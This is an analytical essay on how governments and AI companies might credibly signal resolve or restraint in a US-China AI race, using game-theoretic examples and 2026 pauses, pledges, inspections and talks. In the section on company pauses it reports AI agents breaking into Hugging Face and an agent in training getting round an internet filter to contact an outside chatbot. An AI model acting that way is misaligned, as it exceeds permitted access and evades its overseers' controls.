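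Audience costs are likely to be weaker in AI than in territorial disputes, because voters would find it harder to tell whether a leader had backed down. If a president promised to act against fully autonomous AI research in China, and American intelligence agencies then disagreed about whether that research had begun, he could do nothing and say that China hadn't crossed the line. Suppose voters had only an even chance of noticing that the defender had given way over the training limit. An irresolute defender facing a penalty of 4 would then lose only 2 on average by giving way, less than the 3.2 it would lose by fighting, so it would give way after all. An AI promise commits a leader only if the public can see whether he has kept it, and inspectors who publish their findings could help with that.

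### From survey participants to leaders

Surveys of ordinary people may not show how national leaders judge signals of resolve. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) surveyed both members of the public and Israeli decision makers from the Knesset, the country's parliament. Both groups saw a state as more resolute when it sank costs or tied its hands. The leaders differed considerably in how much they believed the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

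There is some reason to believe that leaders think about signals much as other people do. Because researchers assign the signals at random, the experiments also show that the cost itself changes people's minds, which case studies can't show. However, participants are told exactly what the signal cost, and they have no history with Country X. In a real crisis, Chinese officials would have to estimate the cost of an American gesture themselves, and they would already have strong opinions about the United States. The experiments show that a costly signal can work, but not how costly it would have to be to convince a particular rival.

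### Signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, is the fullest application of this theory to AI, and it uses the same four mechanisms. Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test models and votes in international bodies. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities. It counts regular verification and the tracking of chips in data centres as installment costs. For reducible costs, it suggests investing in models that are easier to interpret.

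The study lists kinds of costs that a government or company could incur, but doesn't explain what observers could learn from them. A testing facility is expensive, but a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would also have reason to build one, to find out whether its models worked. The study also describes costly signals in general as acts that harm the sender if it breaks its word. That description fits tied hands but not sunk costs, which the sender incurs even if it does everything it promised.

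The study's three cases are military AI, the American government's promotion of "democratic AI", and private companies' release of large language models. In the third, it contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card" describing the risks of its GPT-4 model, but the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had already prompted competitors to hurry, which overshadowed the card's message. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. The study counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and says the delay showed a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes this passage.

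Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and according to The Decoder, that comparison led to a confrontation with the chief executive, Sam Altman, who allegedly tried to have her removed before the board briefly dismissed him. She still judges companies partly by what they hold back. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, she called it a positive sign.

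Imbrie, Daniels and Toner warn that a sender may send several messages at once, which can support or contradict each other. When Washington promotes AI that respects human rights and privacy, it shows a commitment to those values, but it may also alienate partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy. Companies also send messages, sometimes unintentionally. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that public and private messages can be powerful when they agree.

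A costly act reveals less about resolve the more it benefits the sender in other ways. Game Theory 101, a set of lecture notes, points out that sanctions can serve as costly signals because they hurt the country that imposes them. An American ban on selling AI chips to China, for example, costs American companies money, so Beijing might see it as evidence that Washington cares a great deal about its lead. But the ban also slows Chinese AI, which Washington might want even if it would never risk a conflict, so the ban can be hard to interpret on its own.

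Preparations for a crisis are ambiguous for a different reason, since a government that evacuates civilians out of prudence may seem to be moving towards war (*Decoding intentions behind AI*, The Japan Times, 2023). Quek treats the same act as a signal of resolve in the Cuban crisis. If China moved researchers and backup copies of its models out of a vulnerable data centre, American officials would have to judge whether China was expecting an attack or planning one.

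Later writing has mostly called for clearer signals without testing which ones work. CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) announced an article in which Daniels stressed the importance of such signals when discussing President Biden's executive order on AI. The order proved a weak way of tying hands, because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* calls for governments and companies to fund research and pilot projects on credible signaling. He argues that without believable signals, developers will cut corners on safety for fear that others will take advantage of them.

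AI could also give states a new way to tie their hands. A government could set up an automated system to retaliate if sensors detected a forbidden act, so that its leaders could not back down. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that such threats could make escalation harder to control. It also cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of a mistake by an AI-directed system than of a human error, partly because they want to punish the rival for delegating lethal decisions to a machine. A president who has promised to retaliate can still hold back if he learns that the sensors were wrong, but an automated system he cannot override would attack anyway.

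## Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

A government that leads in AI may want its rival to believe both that it would fight over a broken agreement and that it would leave the rival alone if it won the race. Restraint is harder to show because the government would have to keep that promise after AI had made it much stronger, when the rival could no longer punish it for changing its mind. It would carry out a threat to fight soon, with roughly the power it already has.

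Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds that restraint is harder to signal than resolve partly because growing power makes threats more believable and reassurances less so. A rising state that is willing to fight today will be even more willing once it is stronger, but one that cooperates today may be doing so only because it is still weak. A hostile rising state also has a strong reason to hide its aims, since showing them early could provoke others into stopping its rise. Yoder thinks this helps to explain why American observers found China's intentions so hard to judge in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to change the international order, but a hostile China would have behaved in the same way, because cooperation was helping its economy to grow. In AI, the Americans may be the ones who have to convince China that they would keep behaving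 well after they no longer needed to.

Reassurance also tends to hurt honest senders. A leader who means to fight loses nothing by promising to, because he will never face the penalty for backing down, and any weapons he buys to show resolve will help him fight. But a peaceful state that cuts its forces, or comes to depend on trade with a rival, becomes easier for the rival or some third country to attack. If the United States destroyed its best offensive cyber models to reassure China, it couldn't use them against Russia either. Peaceful states therefore tend to send small signals, which hostile states can copy without giving up much.

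A peaceful leader also cannot count on voters to punish him for breaking his word. People who would punish him for backing down from a threat may not mind if he breaks a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible. Allies might also punish him for breaking a promise, but only if they disapproved, and they may well fear the same adversary.

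A rival may also be unsure why a state is acting. China could want the South China Sea for its resources or for reasons of national identity, which would matter little to the United States. It could also want to control trade routes, which would matter a great deal. A hostile state will offer the more innocent explanation, as Nazi Germany did when it claimed it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. A government with a worrying AI project could always say it was for medical research or defence against hackers. States that bargain over a known conflict have less reason to lie about their priorities, because they want concessions on whatever they value most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

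### When a concession builds trust

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy states can still reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose a government is considering a concession and thinks its rival is equally likely to cooperate in response or to exploit it. If the rival exploits the concession, the government loses 6. If the rival cooperates, a trustworthy government gains 10, but an untrustworthy one expects to gain only 4, because it would soon cheat and lose the rival's cooperation. The concession is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 to the trustworthy government and 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 to the untrustworthy one. Only the trustworthy government would make the concession, so a rival that sees it can conclude that the government is trustworthy.

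Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, arguing that he won American trust once he sent costly signals such as withdrawing Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the predicted direction of the signalling effects.

AI could reverse the condition the model depends on. Suppose the rival's cooperation would give an untrustworthy government time to build an AI system that made it dominant, and the government values dominance at 100. The same concession is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 6 = 47 to the untrustworthy government and still only 2 to the trustworthy one. Both would make it, but the untrustworthy government would accept far more risk to do so. No laboratory can offer participants a prize like this, so the experiments don't show how people would judge a concession made with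 such a prize at stake.

### The game in *Demonstrating Restraint*

Patell and Guest study this problem in a game adapted from Fearon's model of threats. State A is ahead in AI, and state B fears what A will do with its lead. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which.

First, A chooses whether to send a signal and how large to make it. B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive attack, which would end the game. If B doesn't attack, A gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate B.

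Suppose each side loses 20 if B attacks. If B doesn't attack and A holds back, both get 0. If A dominates B, B loses 200, while A gains 100 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. B can accept up to a 10% risk of domination, since a 10% chance of losing 200 is as bad as a certain loss of 20. Suppose also that B expects the worst and attacks if it sees no signal.

If a restrained A incurs a sunk cost and B believes the signal, A avoids losing 20 in an attack, so it will accept a sunk cost of at most 20. An aggressive A also avoids that loss and then gains 100 by dominating B, so it will accept up to 120. An aggressive A would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, and B learns nothing from seeing A incur it. Installment costs have the same defect, because A must bear them whatever it does with its lead.

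Sunk costs worked in the dispute over a training limit because a resolute defender gained more from being believed than an irresolute one. Here an aggressive A gains more from being believed than a restrained A, so raising the cost of the signal deters the restrained A first. At a cost of 50, for example, only an aggressive A would send the signal, because a restrained A would rather suffer the attack.

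A penalty for breaking a promise is more useful. If A would lose 100 or more by dominating B, even an aggressive A would gain nothing by doing so. Both types make the promise and keep it, and B can refrain from attacking without knowing which type it faces. But if the penalty is only 80, an aggressive A can make the promise, break it and still gain 20. A refundable deposit, which is a reducible cost in Quek's terms, must also put at least 100 at stake.

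Such a penalty changes what an aggressive A does but doesn't reveal that A is aggressive. In the basic game, tied hands can never separate the types, because an aggressive A can always promise restraint and avoid the attack. It can then keep its word for a payoff of 0, or break it if that gives a higher payoff. Both are better than losing 20 in a war.

Patell and Guest find one exception, which arises when an aggressive A fears that B will catch up if A doesn't use its lead, and would prefer an immediate war to that outcome. A's promise of restraint can then reveal its type if the penalty for breaking it is at least 120, the value of dominance plus the loss from war. For example, suppose an aggressive A would lose 30 by leaving its lead unused, and the penalty is 130. After promising restraint, it would lose 30 whether it kept the promise or broke it, so it would rather refuse to promise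 and lose 20 in a war. A restrained A doesn't have this fear and is willing to promise, so B learns which type it faces. B then attacks the aggressive type, so revealing intentions this way leads to the war the signal was supposed to prevent.

### Growing power and changing governments

In the game, penalties keep their value after A obtains its advantage. In reality, the advantage could make them much less painful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose A puts up assets that are worth 100 to it today. If AI then makes A ten times richer, losing the same assets may hurt it only a tenth as much, and an aggressive A would give up 10 to gain 100.

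A damaged reputation might matter less too. States punish each other's broken promises by refusing to cooperate later, but a state that dominated the rest would hardly need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter a little, since a government might prefer to lead a prosperous and admired country than to rule the world as a tyrant. They doubt that reputation would be enough on its own.

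Patell and Guest's other worry, the type shift problem, is that the government that makes the promise may not be the one that has to keep it. The United States elects a president every four years, and even a president who sincerely promises restraint may change their mind once dominance is within reach. In the example, B tolerates at most a 10% chance that A turns aggressive and breaks its word. If each election had a 5% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, and such a government stayed in office, the risk would be just under 10% after two elections and about 14% after three.

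Patell and Guest apply this calculation to a promise backed by a penalty, but it holds only if the penalty would not restrain the new government. A penalty of 100 would also deter a successor that valued dominance at 100, though not one that valued it at 150. A large penalty is therefore much more reliable after a change of government than a signal that only reveals what the present leaders want, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, which Patell and Guest also suggest.

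### Promises written into AI systems

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the specifications of American models, which developers would train to act on it. The United States has already promised this respect in the UN Charter and in its Shanghai Communiqué with China.

In its modest form, the rule is a public promise. Outsiders could see if a developer deleted it from a published specification. The government could also set up a public process for changing specifications, audit any model that had the rule removed, and limit access to that model to very few people. These steps would make breaking the promise somewhat harder and more embarrassing, but a government that expected to gain 100 from dominance would probably accept that. Spending money to make models follow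 their specifications would also be a poor signal, because developers want obedient models anyway.

A more ambitious version would make all American AI refuse to help destroy another state, whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, because it removes an option instead of attaching a penalty to it. A rival would need to verify that the known models refused such orders, that nobody had retrained a copy to obey them, and that there were no secret models elsewhere. Inspectors are far from able to check all of this, and developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably.

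The guarantee could fail even if every model obeyed it. A model that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in materials science that human engineers could use in weapons. Forbidding all such research would give up many of AI's benefits. The model might also help build a successor without the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider making each model refuse to work on any successor that lacks it. But developers might then be unable to correct a model's dangerous mistakes, and someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

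Rules built into chips might survive a change of government better. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe AI chips with an extra processor that enforces rules about what the chip may compute. The chips would accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states had signed them cryptographically, so a new American president couldn't rewrite the rules alone. The president could start producing ordinary chips again, but this would take time, and other states could react.

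Their plan requires states to trust the design and manufacture of every chip. If inspectors tested one chip in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single one. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised chip might be enough to extract a powerful model. It is also hard to build a chip that detects dangerous calculations, since the danger often depends on how people use the result. According to Patell and Guest, the technology might still need several years of development.

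### Limits on secret programmes and first strikes

The United States could instead make it harder for a president to use an AI lead secretly. The Pentagon might place new weapons that came out of AI research in a Special Access Program, which protects its most sensitive technology. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff hear about them. Patell and Guest suggest ending such waivers for AI-derived weapons.

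They also suggest stronger congressional control over the use of force. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without prior approval, on the understanding that they report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. An AI-assisted first strike might be over before the report was due. New laws would need careful wording to cover such attacks. A 2014 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or would probably last, more than a week. A cyberattack by AI systems could fall outside that definition because it could end within hours and involve no soldiers.

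Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees before an operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can inform only eight congressional leaders. If he tells nobody beforehand, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase whose meaning Congress and the White House have disputed. Patell and Guest suggest replacing it with a fixed deadline.

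A rival could read these laws but could not attend a classified briefing. It would have to trust that the president had told Congress the truth, that Congress would object, and that he would listen. Members of Congress might also want to use the advantage themselves. Oversight is best at preventing a small group around the president from acting alone, so it should reassure a rival only if that is what the rival fears.

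### Assets that a government would lose

In an escrow, an independent third party holds assets and returns them only if their owner keeps its word. Money is awkward to use because the owner eventually wants it back, and could attack as soon as it was returned. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely and indefinitely, but if the United States launched an attack that threatened a rival's survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

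The rival would have to verify that the chips were there, that the United States could not do without them, and that the host was willing to act. Inspectors could check the first quite easily. But the United States could build more data centres at home until the chips abroad hardly mattered. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government seems unlikely to give up world dominance to recover an artefact, even the original Declaration of Independence.

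The host might also fear punishing a country that had just become dominant. An aggressive United States could attack the host and the rival at once to recover its chips, although having two targets would make the operation harder.

A restrained United States would also have to trust the host. In the game, a restrained A will accept an expected loss of up to 20 to avoid a war. If it deposited assets worth 100 and saw a 25% chance that the host would seize them without good reason, it would expect to lose 25 and would refuse the arrangement. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive government is therefore risky for a restrained one too.

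An automatic penalty would remove the need for a brave host. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar rule. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But people still had to report the breach, and governments had to enforce the sanctions.

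For a switch to work without anyone's cooperation, both sides would have to verify that the sensors were reliable and that the data centres were essential. An aggressive American government would try to hide its strike from the sensors, and a hostile rival would try to fake a strike, because a false alarm would cripple American forces. With a penalty of 100, a restrained government would refuse the switch if it expected more than a 20% chance of a false alarm. An override would reduce this danger, but an aggressive government could use it too. Such a government could also build new systems without the switch, though the expense might discourage it.

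### Weapons that cannot strike first

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, meaning weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. For example, a missile battery might fire only if it detected signs of an enemy attack. If all of a country's powerful weapons worked like this, the country could defend itself but couldn't strike first.

A rival would need to know that the limits were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the United States was not building unrestricted replacements. It would also need to know that shields made up most of the American arsenal, but existing missiles have no such limits. Nuclear weapons already carry locks that stop unauthorised individuals from firing them, but these locks don't restrain the government that owns the weapons.

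The weapon would have to determine whether an attack had taken place, but its owner might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. Patell and Guest think geographical limits would be simpler, since a missile that disabled itself in a rival's airspace would only need to detect its location. But the missile couldn't retaliate against that rival either, so the United States would lose part of its deterrent.

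Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose AI can tell offence from defence and refuses to take part in an offensive. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report and admit that the distinction is tricky. A strike on missiles inside enemy territory could be defensive if the enemy was about to launch them.

Even a purely defensive weapon might frighten a rival. Aarne and Petrie point out that highly advanced missile defences would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A perfect shield would allow the United States to use its ordinary missiles without fear of retaliation. A promise not to build such a shield might therefore reassure rivals more than a promise to build only defensive weapons.

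### When the rival has doubts

In the game, A is certain to obtain a decisive advantage if B lets it. Patell and Guest think a real rival would be less sure that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it. They argue that partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

They are right up to a point in this example. Suppose B still tolerates a 10% risk of domination and thinks there is a 30% chance that A is aggressive. If B is certain that A will be able to dominate it, the risk is 30% and B attacks. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will be able to dominate it, the risk is 15%, and A can prevent an attack by persuading B that the chance of aggression is 20%, which lowers the risk to 10%. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that A will be able to dominate it, the risk is 7.5%, and B doesn't attack even without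 reassurance.

By Bayes' rule, a signal would lower B's estimate of aggression from 30% to 20% if aggressive governments were 58% as likely as restrained ones to send it. Meeting this condition is much easier than finding a penalty of 100. But doubt doesn't make sunk costs informative. If A also thought there was a 50% chance that dominance was possible, an aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 0.5 × 100 + 20 = 70 to be believed, still far more than a restrained A would. Aggressive governments would therefore always copy the signal, and B's estimate would stay at 30%.

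Partial reassurance therefore requires some aggressive governments to reveal their aims. Yoder notes that in many models the greediest states do this, because they would rather pursue their aims at once than wait. B could encourage this by opposing A to a limited degree whatever A does, so that a hostile A gains less by pretending to be restrained. But this would also hurt a restrained A and might make it less friendly.

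Doubt about whether an attempt to dominate B would succeed helps A signal restraint through penalties more than through sunk costs. Suppose A would gain 100 if the attempt succeeded and lose 100 if it failed, and the probability of success is 0.7. The attempt is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 to A, so a penalty of 40 is enough to deter it. B can reduce the necessary penalty further by hiding and dispersing its nuclear weapons, which makes an attempt more likely to fail. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would be very hard to overcome, modest promises may be quite credible.

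B might also doubt that an attack would work. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. They also expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. In the example, if an attack had only a 50% chance of preventing domination, B would tolerate a 20% risk of it instead of 10%.

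But B's doubts about whether dominance is possible may not last. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if its rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. B might accept a 20% chance that A is aggressive while it thinks there is a 50% chance that dominance is possible. Once it is sure that dominance is possible, it will accept only a 10% chance. A would then need to reassure B more strongly just as its growing lead made its earlier promises less convincing.

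Some measures meant to show restraint could convince B that dominance is possible. Patell and Guest warn that new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead others to think that the United States expects to have such weapons soon. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is aggressive and a 30% chance that dominance is possible, so a 9% chance that both are true. A then announces strict limits on its future AI weapons. B lowers its estimate that A is aggressive to 25% but raises its estimate that dominance is possible to 50%. The combined risk rises to 12.5%, and B attacks. Patell and Guest expect the benefits of restraint to outweigh this danger, which seems reasonable for general rules that don't point to a particular breakthrough.

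A rival that expected to catch up would need reassurance only until it did, so temporary measures, such as a deposit that lasts for several years after an AI milestone, are more useful than they look in the game. A rival that expected to fall further behind would need reassurance that lasted. Aarne and Petrie argue that if it accepted a promise to respect its sovereignty now, it might be hopelessly weak by the time some unforeseen technology made the promise inadequate. It might therefore use its remaining military and economic leverage early, to demand access to the leader's models or a veto over new training runs. The leader would much prefer to give a promise, but even a sincere promise might not be enough to reassure the rival.

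## Pauses, pledges and accepted inspections as evidence of intent

Chinese officials who want to know what Americans would do with an AI lead can study how American companies and officials behaved in 2026. Some companies paused training or promised to admit outside evaluators, and the US government agreed to hold talks with China. How much such an act reveals about the actor's plans depends on the answers to four questions.

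The most important question about a pause, pledge or accepted inspection is whether an actor with hostile plans would have done the same. Any company would stop a training run if its data centre caught fire, so stopping it would be no evidence of peaceful plans. It also matters whether the rival can see the act, since a company can announce that it has stopped training while its chips keep running. A third question is how fast the actor could reverse the act. A company can restart a paused run within hours, but a state that dismantled a chip factory would need years to rebuild it. Finally, it matters whether the act binds the government or only a company. A president who wanted to use AI against China wouldn't have to keep a company's promises, and could turn to a competitor if the company refused to help.

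### Inspectors as witnesses

Inspectors can't see what a government plans to do, but they can verify that it has taken a costly action. Suppose the American government could get a trade deal worth 10 to it by leaving a large cluster idle for six months. The idle chips would cost it 6 in lost business, so a restrained government would gain 4. An aggressive government also wants dominance, which it values at 100. If the delay lowered its chance of dominance by 10 percentage points, it would lose another 10 and end up 6 worse off, so it would reject the deal.

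This works because a government gains only a trade deal by being believed. If being believed would prevent an attack, an aggressive government might idle the cluster too, and the pause would then reassure the rival only by making dominance less likely.

An aggressive government could also accept the deal and secretly keep training. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the government is aggressive. Suppose also that half of restrained governments would idle the cluster, but only 10% of aggressive ones would. If another 40% of aggressive governments would falsely claim to have idled it, both kinds would make the claim equally often, and the rival's estimate would stay at 30%. But if inspectors exposed every false claim, a claim that passed inspection would lower the estimate to 8%. If they exposed only four in five false claims, a claim that passed would lower it to 13%.

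Accurate inspection is more useful for judging intent when it verifies a pause than when it counts chips, because restrained governments are more willing than aggressive ones to leave a cluster idle.

Inspectors would need to confirm that a pause was costly to the developer, as well as that it was happening. If a developer moved its training to rented chips in another country, its own cluster would be idle but it would lose little more than the rent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that would make this harder. States would locate existing AI chips, bring them together in monitored facilities and track new ones as they left the factory. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The United States and China could each verify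 this independently, so neither would have to rely on a third party it didn't trust.

### Agreeing to be inspected

A government that agrees to inspections gives its rival some evidence before the inspectors find anything. Suppose an agreement is worth 8 to a government, but letting inspectors in would expose secrets worth 5. A government with nothing to hide gains 3 by accepting. A hostile government with a forbidden training project would gain 3 if the inspectors missed the project, but would lose a further 20 if they found it. If they had a 60% chance of finding it, the hostile government would expect to lose 9 and would refuse. If they had less than a 15% chance, it would accept. Agreeing to inspections that a cheat could easily pass, such as visits to declared sites only, is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

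Even thorough inspections won't deter a hostile government from signing an agreement if it hasn't started its project yet. It can let the inspectors in now and expel them later, and in the meantime its own inspectors may learn useful things about its rival. North Korea had to accept inspections as a member of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and then withdrew in 2003.

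A government may also accept inspections because it fears the technology. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted unprecedented nuclear inspections because they thought nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A government that feared losing control of AI might likewise accept inspectors while still planning to dominate its rival if AI proved controllable.

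Refusal is harder to interpret when an inspection is intrusive, because many peaceful governments would also refuse in order to protect their secrets. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile, and that 60% of peaceful governments and 20% of hostile ones would accept a moderate inspection. Acceptance would lower its estimate to about 13%, and refusal would raise it to 46%. If a more intrusive inspection halved both acceptance rates, acceptance would be just as reassuring, but refusal would raise the estimate to only 36%. A government that wants to test its rival's intentions should therefore offer an inspection that a peaceful rival could easily accept.

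### Promises and pauses by companies

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that wanted to win whatever the risk would have made this change, but so would a cautious one that expected less careful companies to overtake it. The change therefore reveals little about what Anthropic would do with a lead.

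Anthropic's policy change is better evidence of how much voluntary promises are worth. The company could rewrite its own policy, and no penalty was large enough to stop it. To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly, when it could have kept the promise on paper and ignored it. But the new condition makes the company less likely to pause as its competitors catch up, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

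OpenAI did stop some of its work. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August the company announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent in training got round an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

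These pauses are weak evidence of intentions towards China, because a company that wanted to help its government dominate China would also have stopped. It would need models that obeyed orders, and OpenAI's models had just disobeyed them. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers also has reason to pause to satisfy its lawyers, customers and regulators.

The pauses might still reassure Chinese officials who mainly feared an accident. Shelving a release costs money, and a company that cared only about speed might have fixed the filter and carried on. The pauses are therefore some evidence that OpenAI will slow down when it can see that its safeguards have failed, but weaker evidence that it would slow down before anything had gone wrong.

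The pauses also did little to reduce the United States' lead. Finke estimates that the country is about seven months ahead of China, so two weeks is roughly a fifteenth of its lead, and OpenAI's competitors kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A national pause of that length would be a much larger sacrifice than any OpenAI made, and a government determined to dominate would be very reluctant to make it.

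Chinese officials would also have to take OpenAI's word for much of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated what the agents had done in the July attack, which is different from checking that the training chips were idle in August. OpenAI could have let an outside inspector confirm the pause at little extra cost, and a confirmed pause would have been better evidence for foreign governments even if OpenAI had paused for purely commercial reasons.

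On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the company committed to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Musk gave up nothing by posting this, but Anthropic and OpenAI could lose more from their commitments, because evaluators who work inside a company every day may see things that its managers would prefer to hide.

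A company planning a secret project for the government would find an evaluator on site awkward. But it could put the project in a separate building, or the government could run the project itself. The evaluators might also be looking for dangerous behaviour in models, and have no reason to ask what officials planned to do with those models. And it isn't obvious why Beijing should believe American evaluators, since Washington might be able to silence them.

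The companies also had selfish reasons to make these commitments. Altman's promise meant that Anthropic's put it at less of a disadvantage, since a leading competitor would now bear a similar burden. Companies that expect regulation also benefit from showing lawmakers an arrangement the companies would accept. The commitments will be stronger evidence of intent once evaluators have published findings that embarrass a company and kept their access afterwards.

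### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

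Even with a president's signature, the accord places these duties on the companies, and none of them would limit what the government did with the companies' models. A government that wanted to dominate China would be glad to have well-run AI companies at home, so it would have signed too. The auditors could still be useful witnesses if they published their findings, for example by confirming that a company had stopped a training run.

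The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, each government published a text on the dialogue and the new channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost the same except for the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports.

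Matching texts make a broken promise easier to notice. Both governments had promised another exchange by the end of November, so either could have complained if the other did not attend. The promise constrained both a little, but a hostile government would also be willing to attend a meeting.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi then reached their unwritten understanding in Shenzhen about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as The Straits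 Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.

Violations of the Shenzhen understanding would be hard to detect. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. It adds that China's account of the meeting did not mention any limits on military systems. A government could therefore automate nearly all its targeting, have one officer approve the operation, and claim to have kept its word.

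The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網), but it is unclear whether it took place. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability. This is weak evidence of his intent, because an official who did want to strangle China would say the same. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) also describes two rounds of military talks in November and slow work on a memorandum about preventing accidents. American officials disagreed about the memorandum, which suggests that at least some of them expected it to have drawbacks.

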